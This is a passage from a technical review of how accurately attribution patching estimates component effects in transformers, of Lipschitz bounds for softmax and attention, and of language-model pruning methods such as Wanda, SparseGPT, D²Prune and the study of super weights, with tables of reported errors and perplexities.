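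To catch such cases, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. If one later layer of a 24-layer model carries the whole indirect effect, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00 and raises the average from 0.01 to 0.05. This is only half the true effect, but it makes the component much harder to overlook. The extra passes helped less in averages over many prompts, because the cancellations differed from prompt to prompt.

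Kramár and colleagues judged the estimates by how well they ranked components, so their results do not show how accurate the estimated sizes were. Pruning changes whole layers, where they expect attribution patching to be less reliable than for single heads or neurons because larger changes produce a less linear response.

### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the rest of the network rather than to the softmax or activation function right next to the changed component. Correcting the estimates with the second derivative of the changed neuron's own activation function produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

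The two studies changed different things, so this does not necessarily contradict the success of the softmax correction. Kramár and colleagues replaced queries and keys, which feed straight into a softmax. In their attention experiments, Zhang and Wang replaced a head's output, which comes after its softmax. Softmaxes in later layers can still saturate in response, and their curvature is part of the network's curvature.

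The type of component made a large difference. These are the median relative errors for Pythia-410M when Zhang and Wang replaced one token of the prompt with a random one:

| Changed component | First-order error | Error with second-order term |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
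| The whole vector at one position | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Pruning the first matrix of an MLP block changes the neurons' values before the activation function, and pruning the second changes the block's whole output. For whole MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first-order estimate had a median error of 45.6%. The low errors for attention heads may therefore understate the error for pruning MLP blocks, which hold many of a transformer's weights.

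The experiments that zero a head's output are the closest match to pruning. Across five combinations of model and prompts, the median first-order error was between 9% and 19%, and adding the second-order term reduced it to between 2% and 5%. In four of the five, zeroing a head's output gave a larger first-order error than replacing it with the head's output from another prompt.

### Correcting the estimate in steps

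The second-order term is $\frac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of $m$ with respect to the activation. Differentiating the product $g\cdot\delta$ gives $H\delta$ in one extra backward pass, without ever storing $H$. The remaining error is then at most

$$\frac{L_3\,\|\delta\|^3}{6},$$

where $L_3$ is the fastest rate at which the second derivatives change between the original and the new activation.

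Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ from the second derivatives at three points along that path. The resulting limit was at least as large as the actual error in 82% of cases for GPT-2 and 95% for Gemma-2-2B, so it is not a true bound. Three points can miss the place where the second derivatives change fastest, just as a sampled path bound can miss a peak in the Jacobian. The failures in GPT-2 were concentrated in the first layer, where a change still has to pass through the whole network.

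When $\delta$ is large, the second-order estimate can be worse than the first-order one. Zhang and Wang therefore split the change into $K$ equal steps, recompute both derivatives at the start of each, and add up the results. This divides the limit on the error by $K^2$. In the softmax example, where the first token's score falls by 8, the estimated fall in its share is:

| Method | Estimated fall in share |
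|---|---|
| First-order | 0.02 |
| Second-order, 1 step | 0.10 |
| Second-order, 2 steps | 1.09 |
| Second-order, 4 steps | 0.95 |
| Second-order, 8 steps | 0.89 |
| Actual | 0.88 |

A single second-order step barely improves the estimate, because the second derivative is also tiny at a score of 6. Two steps predict a drop of more than 1, which is impossible for an attention share. Eight steps give a close estimate. The error bound is 10.7 for one step and 0.17 for eight, so it is useful only when the steps are short.

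The reliability score, which divides the second-order term by the first-order term, does flag this failure. For a saturated softmax over two tokens, it is about half the drop in the attention score, or 4 in this example. Zhang and Wang recommend correcting components whose reliability score is above about 0.3. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of those with errors above 50%, but 64% of the components it flagged had smaller errors.

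They also tested the correction on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The next table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name, and in the fact task, it must complete a factual statement.

| Model | Task | First-order | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps |
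|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M | names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The paper emphasizes the 82% reduction in error for Llama-3.1-8B on names, but on facts the same method removed less than a tenth of the error in both large models. Smaller steps may not be enough to fix this. On facts in Gemma-2-2B, averaging the gradient at ten points along the path still left an error of 40.6%, although this average gives the exact effect with enough points. Either the response curves very sharply somewhere along the path, or part of the error has another source.

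In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated words, which helps the model with the name task, has the seventh-largest true effect of the 144 heads. The first-order estimate of its effect was 4.4 times too small and ranked it 27th. Adding the second-order term raised it to 12th, although the corrected estimate was still only about half the true effect. Keeping only the 20 highest-scoring heads would therefore remove this head if they were ranked by the first-order estimate, but not by the corrected one.

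Zhang and Wang report that AtP\* reduced the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%. Their own method had an error of 1.0% but takes about three times as much compute. They had to write their own version of AtP\*, which they describe as linearising the softmax, whereas the original recomputes it exactly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the original method.

All these corrections apply to one component at a time. Changing two components together adds the interaction $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$, and measuring every interaction among the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would mean computing over 500,000 extra terms. Adding up scores is also a problem because the errors of different components on a single prompt tend to have the same sign, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. A hundred errors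 of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only 0.1 if their signs are random.

A few components carry most of the error, and each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. Their remedy is therefore to measure a small number of components exactly and use the errors they find to correct the estimates for the others. A pruning method could similarly delete a few heads or weight blocks, measure the damage, and adjust the remaining scores.

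### Whether attention has a worst-case bound

A path bound avoids saturation errors because it uses the steepest slope along the path instead of the slope at the start. This requires a limit on how steep attention can get, usually the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio between the change in a function's output and the change in its input.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax on its own has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, and that no smaller constant works. Two equal scores reach this constant, because raising one by a tiny amount and lowering the other by the same amount moves each share by half that amount. This gives a valid bound for pruning a query matrix when the layer's inputs stay fixed. In the two-token example, a score change of 8 allows the pair of shares to move by a distance of 4. They actually move by 1.24, and no change could move them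 by more than 1.41, so the bound is useless here.

Attention as a whole has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved. The reason is that attention multiplies inputs by each other to get the scores and then multiplies the resulting shares by the inputs again. Take one head with all its weights equal to 1 and three tokens with inputs 0, $c$ and $-c$. The first token's scores are all 0, so its output is the plain average, 0. Raising its input slightly tilts its attention towards $c$, and the output rises by

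$$\frac{2c^2}{3}+\frac13$$

times as much. That factor is 67 for $c=10$ and 6,667 for $c=100$, and it has no upper limit. Kim and colleagues proposed a variant that computes scores from the distance between queries and keys, with the same weights for both, and proved that it does have a Lipschitz constant.

A limit on the size of the inputs also restores a bound. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved one for the masked attention that language models use. If every input vector has length at most $R$ and the text has $n$ tokens, the constant for one head is at most

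$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|_2\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2R^4(n+1)+n},$$

where $V$ is the value matrix and $A$ is the product of the key and query matrices, divided by the square root of their dimension. Normalisation layers keep the inputs within some $R$ that depends only on the model's parameters, so the bound applies to real transformers. It can be very large. With 100 tokens and both matrix norms equal to 1, it is 25 for $R=1$ and about 1,740 for $R=10$. The average vector lengths that Castin and colleagues measured were between about 15 and 28.

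The bound grows with the square root of the text's length, and specially constructed inputs show this growth in practice. On ordinary text of up to 100 tokens, in BERT and a randomly initialised GPT-2, the steepness grew more slowly, roughly as $n^{1/4}$, so text 16 times as long would double it rather than quadruple it. In the trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than the square root, apparently because the input vectors were larger in longer texts. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, likewise reports explicit bounds for inputs of limited size but none for arbitrary inputs.

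These results describe how attention passes on changes in its inputs, including errors from pruned layers below it. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) derived a tighter bound on how steeply the output can change near a given input, which depends on how the head divides its attention among the tokens. This local bound has the same weakness as the local norm estimate. Castin and colleagues showed that when one token takes nearly all the attention, the derivative of the output reduces to that of an average with fixed attention shares. The terms that come from the scores vanish, so at that point the gradient gives the query and key weights almost no importance.

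Attention can also be designed to limit how steeply its output changes with its inputs. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that attention has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if its queries, keys and values have length 1 and the scores are divided by the dimension. Standard transformers divide by the square root of the dimension, so the result does not cover them.

### Pruning the attention shares directly

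Many pruning methods for language models try to keep each layer's linear result $Wx$ close to the original. But equal errors in the attention scores can have very different effects after the softmax. Lowering the first of two scores by 2 cuts its attention weight by 0.016 if the scores were 6 and 0, but by 0.46 if they were 1 and 0.

Liang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Linear Approximations*, therefore choose which weights to remove by the error in the shares themselves. They multiply a head's query and key matrices into one matrix $W$, so that the scores for a text with input matrix $X$ are $XWX^\top$. They then look for a mask $M$ that minimises

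$$\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(XWX^\top)-\mathrm{softmax}(X(M\odot W)X^\top)\,\big\|_F^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|M\|_F^2 .$$

The mask can take values between 0 and 1 during the search, and at the end the method keeps the weights with the highest mask values. The search starts with every entry at 1. The error in the shares and its gradient are both zero there, for the same reason that the gradient of the output distortion is zero at the original weights. At first, therefore, only the $\lambda$ term changes the mask, and it shrinks all the entries equally. As they shrink, the error in the shares grows, and its gradient opposes further shrinking of the entries that matter most.

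Liang and colleagues prove that this search gets close to the best mask under restrictive conditions. The theorem assumes that every share is at least some positive $\delta$. In a language model, each token gives a share of exactly zero to every later token, so the assumption fails unless it is limited to the allowed positions. Even then, a saturated softmax makes $\delta$ tiny, which weakens the guarantee in the cases that motivate the method. The guarantee also weakens as the smallest weight in $W$ approaches zero, and it covers only the mask before it is rounded to zeros and ones.

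Liang and colleagues report that their method beat Wanda and SparseGPT, two methods based on the linear result, by a large margin on Llama 3.2-1B. However, the combined matrix $W$ can be much larger than the query and key matrices it replaces. With vectors of length 4,096 and a head dimension of 128, the query and key matrices together have about 1 million weights, and $W$ has 16.8 million. Pruning would have to remove about 94% of $W$ just to match the original number of weights.

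*StructPrune* (2025) describes an objective that keeps the query, key, value and output matrices separate and penalises errors in both the attention computation and the block's final output. The method alternates between pruning the weights and updating the activations they should reproduce. Because of the softmax, the problem is not strictly linear. One of the updates uses stochastic gradient descent because the direct solution needs a matrix pseudo-inverse (a generalised inverse), which may be unstable or require a lot of computation.

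## Pruning language models: input-weighted layer errors and single decisive weights

SparseGPT and Wanda, the two methods Liang and colleagues used for comparison, prune one weight matrix at a time and try to preserve its output $Wx$. Because $Wx$ is linear in $W$, there is no Taylor error within the layer. The difficulty is choosing a $\Delta$ that changes $Wx$ little on the inputs the layer receives.

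### Three scores for one layer

Suppose pruning adds $\delta$ to $w$, the row of weights that feeds one unit. For this row, the earlier formula for a layer's average squared error reduces to $\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the calibration data. This error is quadratic in $\delta$, so its second-order expansion is exact even if pruning deletes most of the row. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) point out in *SparseGPT* that the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas are exact for this error, although they are approximate for a network's loss.

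For any given set of removed weights, the best values of the surviving ones come from an ordinary linear regression. Searching over the sets is still impractical, so methods choose the set with a score:

| Method | Score for weight $w_j$ | Part of $\Sigma$ it uses | Adjusts the other weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | $w_j^2$ | none | no |
| Wanda | $w_j^2\,\Sigma_{jj}$ | diagonal | no |
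| SparseGPT | $w_j^2/[\Sigma^{-1}]_{jj}$ | all of it | yes |

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the norm of its input over the calibration data. This ranks weights in the same order as the squared version above. They show that SparseGPT's score reduces to theirs if the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are zero. Magnitude pruning is the right choice only if the inputs are also all of similar size, but in large language models a few input features are about 100 times larger than typical ones.

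The three scores can each pick a different weight. Suppose a unit has three inputs that average zero. The first and third have a correlation of 0.95, and the second is unrelated to both.

| Weight | Typical size of its input | Error from deleting it | Error if the other weights adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 4.00 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.44 | 0.14 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.2 weight, which causes the largest error of the three deletions. Wanda deletes the 0.5 weight, which causes an error 16 times smaller. Optimal Brain Surgeon selects the 0.6 weight, the largest one, because the first input carries nearly the same information as that weight's input. Raising the first weight from 0.2 to 0.314 makes up for most of the deleted weight's contribution.

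SparseGPT approximates that last column. Each row has its own set of surviving weights, so an exact solution would need a separate matrix inverse for every row, and the running time would grow with the fourth power of the layer's width. SparseGPT instead goes through the inputs in a fixed order and, when it deletes a weight, adjusts only the later weights in that row. All the rows can then share one sequence of inverses, so the time grows with the cube of the width. In the example, the 0.6 weight comes last and no later weight can compensate for it, so its score is 1.44 and SparseGPT deletes the 0.5 weight, as Wanda does. It would delete the 0.6 weight if the third input came first. Real layers have thousands of inputs, so most weights have many later weights that can adjust.

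### Comparisons at 50% sparsity

Most of these studies report perplexity, which is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text after each method removed half the weights in every linear layer, without retraining. Frantar and Alistarh measured the OPT models, and Sun and colleagues measured the LLaMA models.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
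|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 969 | 11.55 | not tested |
| OPT-175B | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 | not tested |
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |

After magnitude pruning, OPT-175B did little better than a model that guesses evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and language tasks fell from 70.3% to 31.1%, while SparseGPT kept it at 70.5%. Magnitude pruning could remove only about 10% of OPT-175B's weights before seriously damaging the model. It harmed the LLaMA models much less, so the harm from ignoring the inputs varies a lot between model families.

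These results contradict the norm argument directly, since Wanda and SparseGPT both give a larger $\|\Delta\|_F$ than magnitude pruning and do far less damage.

Sun and colleagues also varied which weights were ranked together. On LLaMA-7B, magnitude pruning gave a perplexity of 17.29 when all the weights in a layer were ranked together, but 8.86 when weights were ranked only against others on the same input. Within each of these groups the size of the input is a common factor, so all three scores produce the same ranking. Nearly three quarters of the increase in perplexity from magnitude pruning therefore came from comparing weights across inputs of different sizes. Wanda ranks weights within each output unit instead of across the whole layer, which lowered its perplexity from 7.95 to 7.26. The same change didn't help on image classifiers.

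The off-diagonal part of $\Sigma$ matters more at higher sparsity. Combining Wanda with SparseGPT's adjustment of the surviving weights made no difference on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, but lowered perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65 at 70%. This makes sense because the more weights a row loses, the more their errors can reinforce each other through correlated inputs.

Wanda needs much less data and computation than SparseGPT. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, it estimates 4,096 numbers, whereas $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With a single calibration sample instead of 128, it still reached a perplexity of 7.66. Scoring LLaMA-7B took 0.54 seconds, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT.

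*When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, which supplied the formula for the layer error in terms of $\Sigma$, also measured that error in its tests on Gemma-2-2B at 50% sparsity:

| Layers | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–8) | 57.4 | 31.9 | 26.7 |
| Middle (9–17) | 47.1 | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| Late (18–25) | 53.7 | 26.5 | 25.0 |

The errors rank as the formula predicts, and magnitude pruning causes about twice the error of the other two methods. However, a smaller layer error did not always mean less damage. The researchers tested how well sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's activations into interpretable features, still worked on the pruned model. Wanda scored better than SparseGPT on eight of the nine measures, although its layer errors were larger.

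### Expanding in the inputs as well

Both methods estimate $\Sigma$ from calibration data, but the model later meets other text. *D²Prune* tries to allow for this by treating the input as a second variable. If the weights change by $\delta$ and the input by $\xi$, the unit's result changes by

$$(w+\delta)\cdot(x+\xi)-w\cdot x=w\cdot\xi+\delta\cdot x+\delta\cdot\xi .$$

The method expands the square of this change to second order in both variables and assumes that the input shift is proportional to the input, $\xi=\lambda x$. It then drops the terms that mix the two changes because it treats $\delta$ as small. This leaves SparseGPT's score plus terms that depend on the activations.

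The mixed terms are of the same order as the terms the method keeps, so small changes alone don't justify dropping them. Suppose the unit's output is 3, $\lambda=0.1$, and the deleted weights contributed 0.3. The shift in the input then adds 0.3, the deletion subtracts 0.3, and $\delta\cdot\xi$ is −0.03. The true squared error is 0.0009, but the sum without the mixed terms is 0.18. The paper reports that the mixed terms were negligible in its experiments, which could be true on average even though they are not negligible in this example.

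The target is also questionable. Different text would change the unpruned layer's output too, and that part of the change isn't damage from pruning. A change caused by shifted inputs should count as error only if pruning earlier layers shifted them.

The gains from the activation terms were small at moderate sparsity. This table gives perplexity on LLaMA-3-8B, which starts at 5.54.

| Sparsity | Wanda | Wanda with activation terms | SparseGPT | SparseGPT with activation terms | Full D²Prune |
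|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.06 | 8.92 | 8.56 | 8.48 | 8.34 |
| 70% | 114.3 | 106.6 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 33.4 |
| 80% | 2,246 | 1,414 | 178 | 171 | 151 |

The paper reports that the new expansion gives a reduction of about 10%, but at 50% sparsity on this model the reduction was between 1% and 2%. The largest gain was for Wanda at 80% sparsity, where both models being compared are useless.

The rest of the improvement comes from attention. *D²Prune* argues that adjusting the surviving query, key and value weights flattens the attention shares, so it leaves one of the three matrices unadjusted and chooses which by perplexity. On LLaMA-2-7B at 70% sparsity, leaving the value weights unadjusted gave the best perplexity, 21.1, compared with 23.5 with all three adjusted. Leaving the query or key weights unadjusted made perplexity worse. But value weights do not affect the attention shares in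 their own layer, so the gain on this model must come from something else.

### Errors that a layer inherits

Suppose that pruning the earlier layers has already changed a layer's input from $x$ to $x'$. The layer's total error then has two parts:

$$W'x'-Wx=W(x'-x)+\Delta x' .$$

Layer-wise methods reduce only the second part. Wanda prunes from the first layer to the last and measures each layer's inputs after pruning the layers before it, so it uses the right $x'$. But its target is still the original weights' output on that damaged input, so the inherited error passes to the next layer. Dong and colleagues' bound adds up such errors across layers, but it multiplies them by products of norms that are usually far too large to predict the damage.

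A layer's squared error also counts all its outputs equally, although later layers may amplify an error in one output and be unaffected by the same error in another. SparseGPT and Wanda use no gradient from the rest of the network, so their scores can't account for this difference.

The Gemma-2-2B experiments suggest that error inherited from earlier layers matters. The middle layers had the smallest errors of their own, yet the autoencoders generally degraded most there. The paper attributes this to early-layer errors building up through the residual connections. The pattern has exceptions. For example, magnitude pruning caused a 13% drop in the share of activation variance explained by the autoencoders in the late layers, compared with 11% in the middle ones.

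The scale of the activations may partly explain this. Judging by the autoencoders' errors on the unpruned model, activation variance is roughly 25 times as large in the late layers as in the early ones, so a layer error of a given size is much larger relative to the signal near the start of the network.

To test the idea, the researchers pruned the early layers by only 20%, then raised the sparsity steadily to 60% by the middle of the network and kept it there. At the same 50% average, perplexity fell from 212 to 148 for Wanda and from 141 to 98 for SparseGPT. All four perplexities are very high, so they are weak evidence about pruned models that still work well.

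Frantar and Alistarh found the opposite pattern in larger models. They removed two of every four consecutive weights in two thirds of the layers of OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, and accuracy was best when they left the last third unpruned. Which layers to protect evidently depends on the model, the pruning pattern or the measure of damage, and none of the layer-wise scores can predict it.

### Weights that a model cannot lose

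Some single weights matter more than billions of others combined. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting one such parameter, which they called a super weight, can raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy to that of guessing. Apple's summary of the paper, *The “Super Weight”*, shows Llama-7B continuing a text sensibly before one weight is deleted and producing gibberish afterward.

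Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models at the positions Yu and colleagues had published. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions with four options each, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
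|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

The measures of damage also disagree widely for OLMo-7B, whose perplexity rose 4,400-fold while its accuracy fell by only 13 points. The accuracy test checks which of four fixed answers the model rates most probable, and a model can still rank those answers after it can no longer write coherent text.

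Subramanian and colleagues then deleted the two largest-magnitude weights from each of five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. This had no measurable effect on perplexity or accuracy. Magnitude is therefore not enough to identify a super weight. The weights deleted from Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 1.20, were larger than OLMo-1B's largest weights, at 0.83.

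The paper concludes that super weights are not universal, but the experiment cannot show this because the two groups of models also differ in how the researchers chose the weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a close relative of Llama-3-8B, where three published positions were decisive, so it may have super weights that a search by magnitude misses. Applying the original selection method to the second group would settle the question. The paper is also inconsistent about how the researchers chose weights in the OLMo models. Its description of the methods mentions selection by magnitude, but its results refer to the published positions.

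### Large activations and short weight changes

Most super weights are in the final matrix of an MLP block. Yu and colleagues find them by looking for spikes in that matrix's inputs and outputs. When a large weight multiplies a large input, one entry of the block's output vector becomes huge, and the residual connections carry this value, called a massive activation, through the later layers. Massive activations appear in fixed entries of the vector and stay nearly constant across texts. Subramanian and colleagues found that the same nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples they tested.

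*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) also links the spikes to the weights. It reports that the direction each layer's linear approximation stretches most, called the layer's singular direction, predicts where the vectors suddenly become very long. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks, have a similar concentration at a larger scale. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026) describes a very small group of these blocks that the models depend on.

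Normalisation is one way that losing a single huge entry could disturb all the others. Suppose a vector has one entry of 1,000 and 4,095 entries of size 1, and normalisation rescales it to length 64. The ordinary entries shrink to 0.064 because the huge one accounts for nearly all the length. If the huge entry disappears, the ordinary entries become 1.0, about 16 times larger than the next block was trained to receive, even if none of the weights that produced them changed.

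The change in the weights is tiny by comparison. OLMo-1B's largest weight is 0.83, so deleting two weights gives a $\Delta$ of length at most 1.2. If the model's 1.28 billion weights were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01, deleting the smaller half of them would give a $\Delta$ of length 95. Judged by the Frobenius norm, deleting the two weights therefore looks about 80 times safer.

A small $\|\Delta\|_F$ limits the damage only if the slopes between the original and pruned weights are also limited. In OLMo-1B, the loss (the logarithm of the perplexity) rose from 2.57 to 10.78. Because the weights moved a distance of at most 1.2, the loss must have a slope of at least 6.8 somewhere between the original and pruned weights. The path bound still holds because it would include that slope. An estimate based on the loss gradient at the trained weights would miss it, since that gradient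 is close to zero.

Smaller changes to these weights can also greatly reduce accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy by training only its top 4,096 candidates for super weights. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, although training typically changed each of these weights by only about 8%. Training 4,096 other weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy to 64.2%.

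### Would a gradient find them?

For a layer $y=Wx$, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is the weight's input $x_j$ times a factor that all the weights in the row share. The second derivative is $x_j^2$ times another shared factor. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that if a super weight's input is $M$ times the typical size, its slope is $M$ times that of an ordinary weight in the row, and its second derivative is $M^2$ times as large.

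By this reasoning, derivative-based scores should find super weights easily. In OLMo-1B, they are on average 58 times larger than the weights around them. With $M=50$, the product of weight and gradient would be 2,900 times as large as a neighbour's, and the Optimal Brain Damage score over 8 million times as large. But this reasoning applies to one input at a time. At a trained minimum, a super weight's gradient averaged over the data could still be close to zero. Its weight-times-gradient score would then be small too, unless the method squares the product before averaging, as Molchanov and colleagues do.

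The measurements support the theory only weakly. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the large inputs were typically 5 to 10 times the average in most layers and 40 to 50 times in a few. The researchers compared candidate super weights with random weights in the same matrices:

| Ratio of candidate to random weight | Predicted | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the loss | about 100 | 0.86 | 2.48 | 74.5 |
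| Change in loss after moving the weight by 0.0001 | well above 1 | 1.09 | 3.39 | 72 |

The typical candidate had slightly less curvature than a random weight and was hardly more sensitive. The paper treats the high maximum as confirmation and attributes the gap to measurement noise. A simpler explanation is that most candidates are not super weights, since no one has shown that deleting them harms this model.

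Published work does not appear to include the gradient or curvature at the weights whose deletion makes OLMo, Mistral or Llama collapse, so it is an open question whether a first-order score would identify them. The normalisation example suggests that the score would be too low but might still rank the weight correctly. If one super weight supplies the whole entry of 1,000, the slope at the original weights predicts that deleting it would raise the ordinary entries by 0.064. The actual rise is 0.94, about 15 times as much, so the prediction fails in the same way as in the $\tanh$ example. Even so, a rise of 0.064 would double every ordinary entry, which is probably much more than the predicted effect of deleting any typical weight.

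Magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT are likely to keep super weights without a separate step to identify them, because both the weights and their inputs are large. Methods that rank weights by the gradient alone are more likely to remove super weights, especially if they average the gradient over the data before taking its magnitude.
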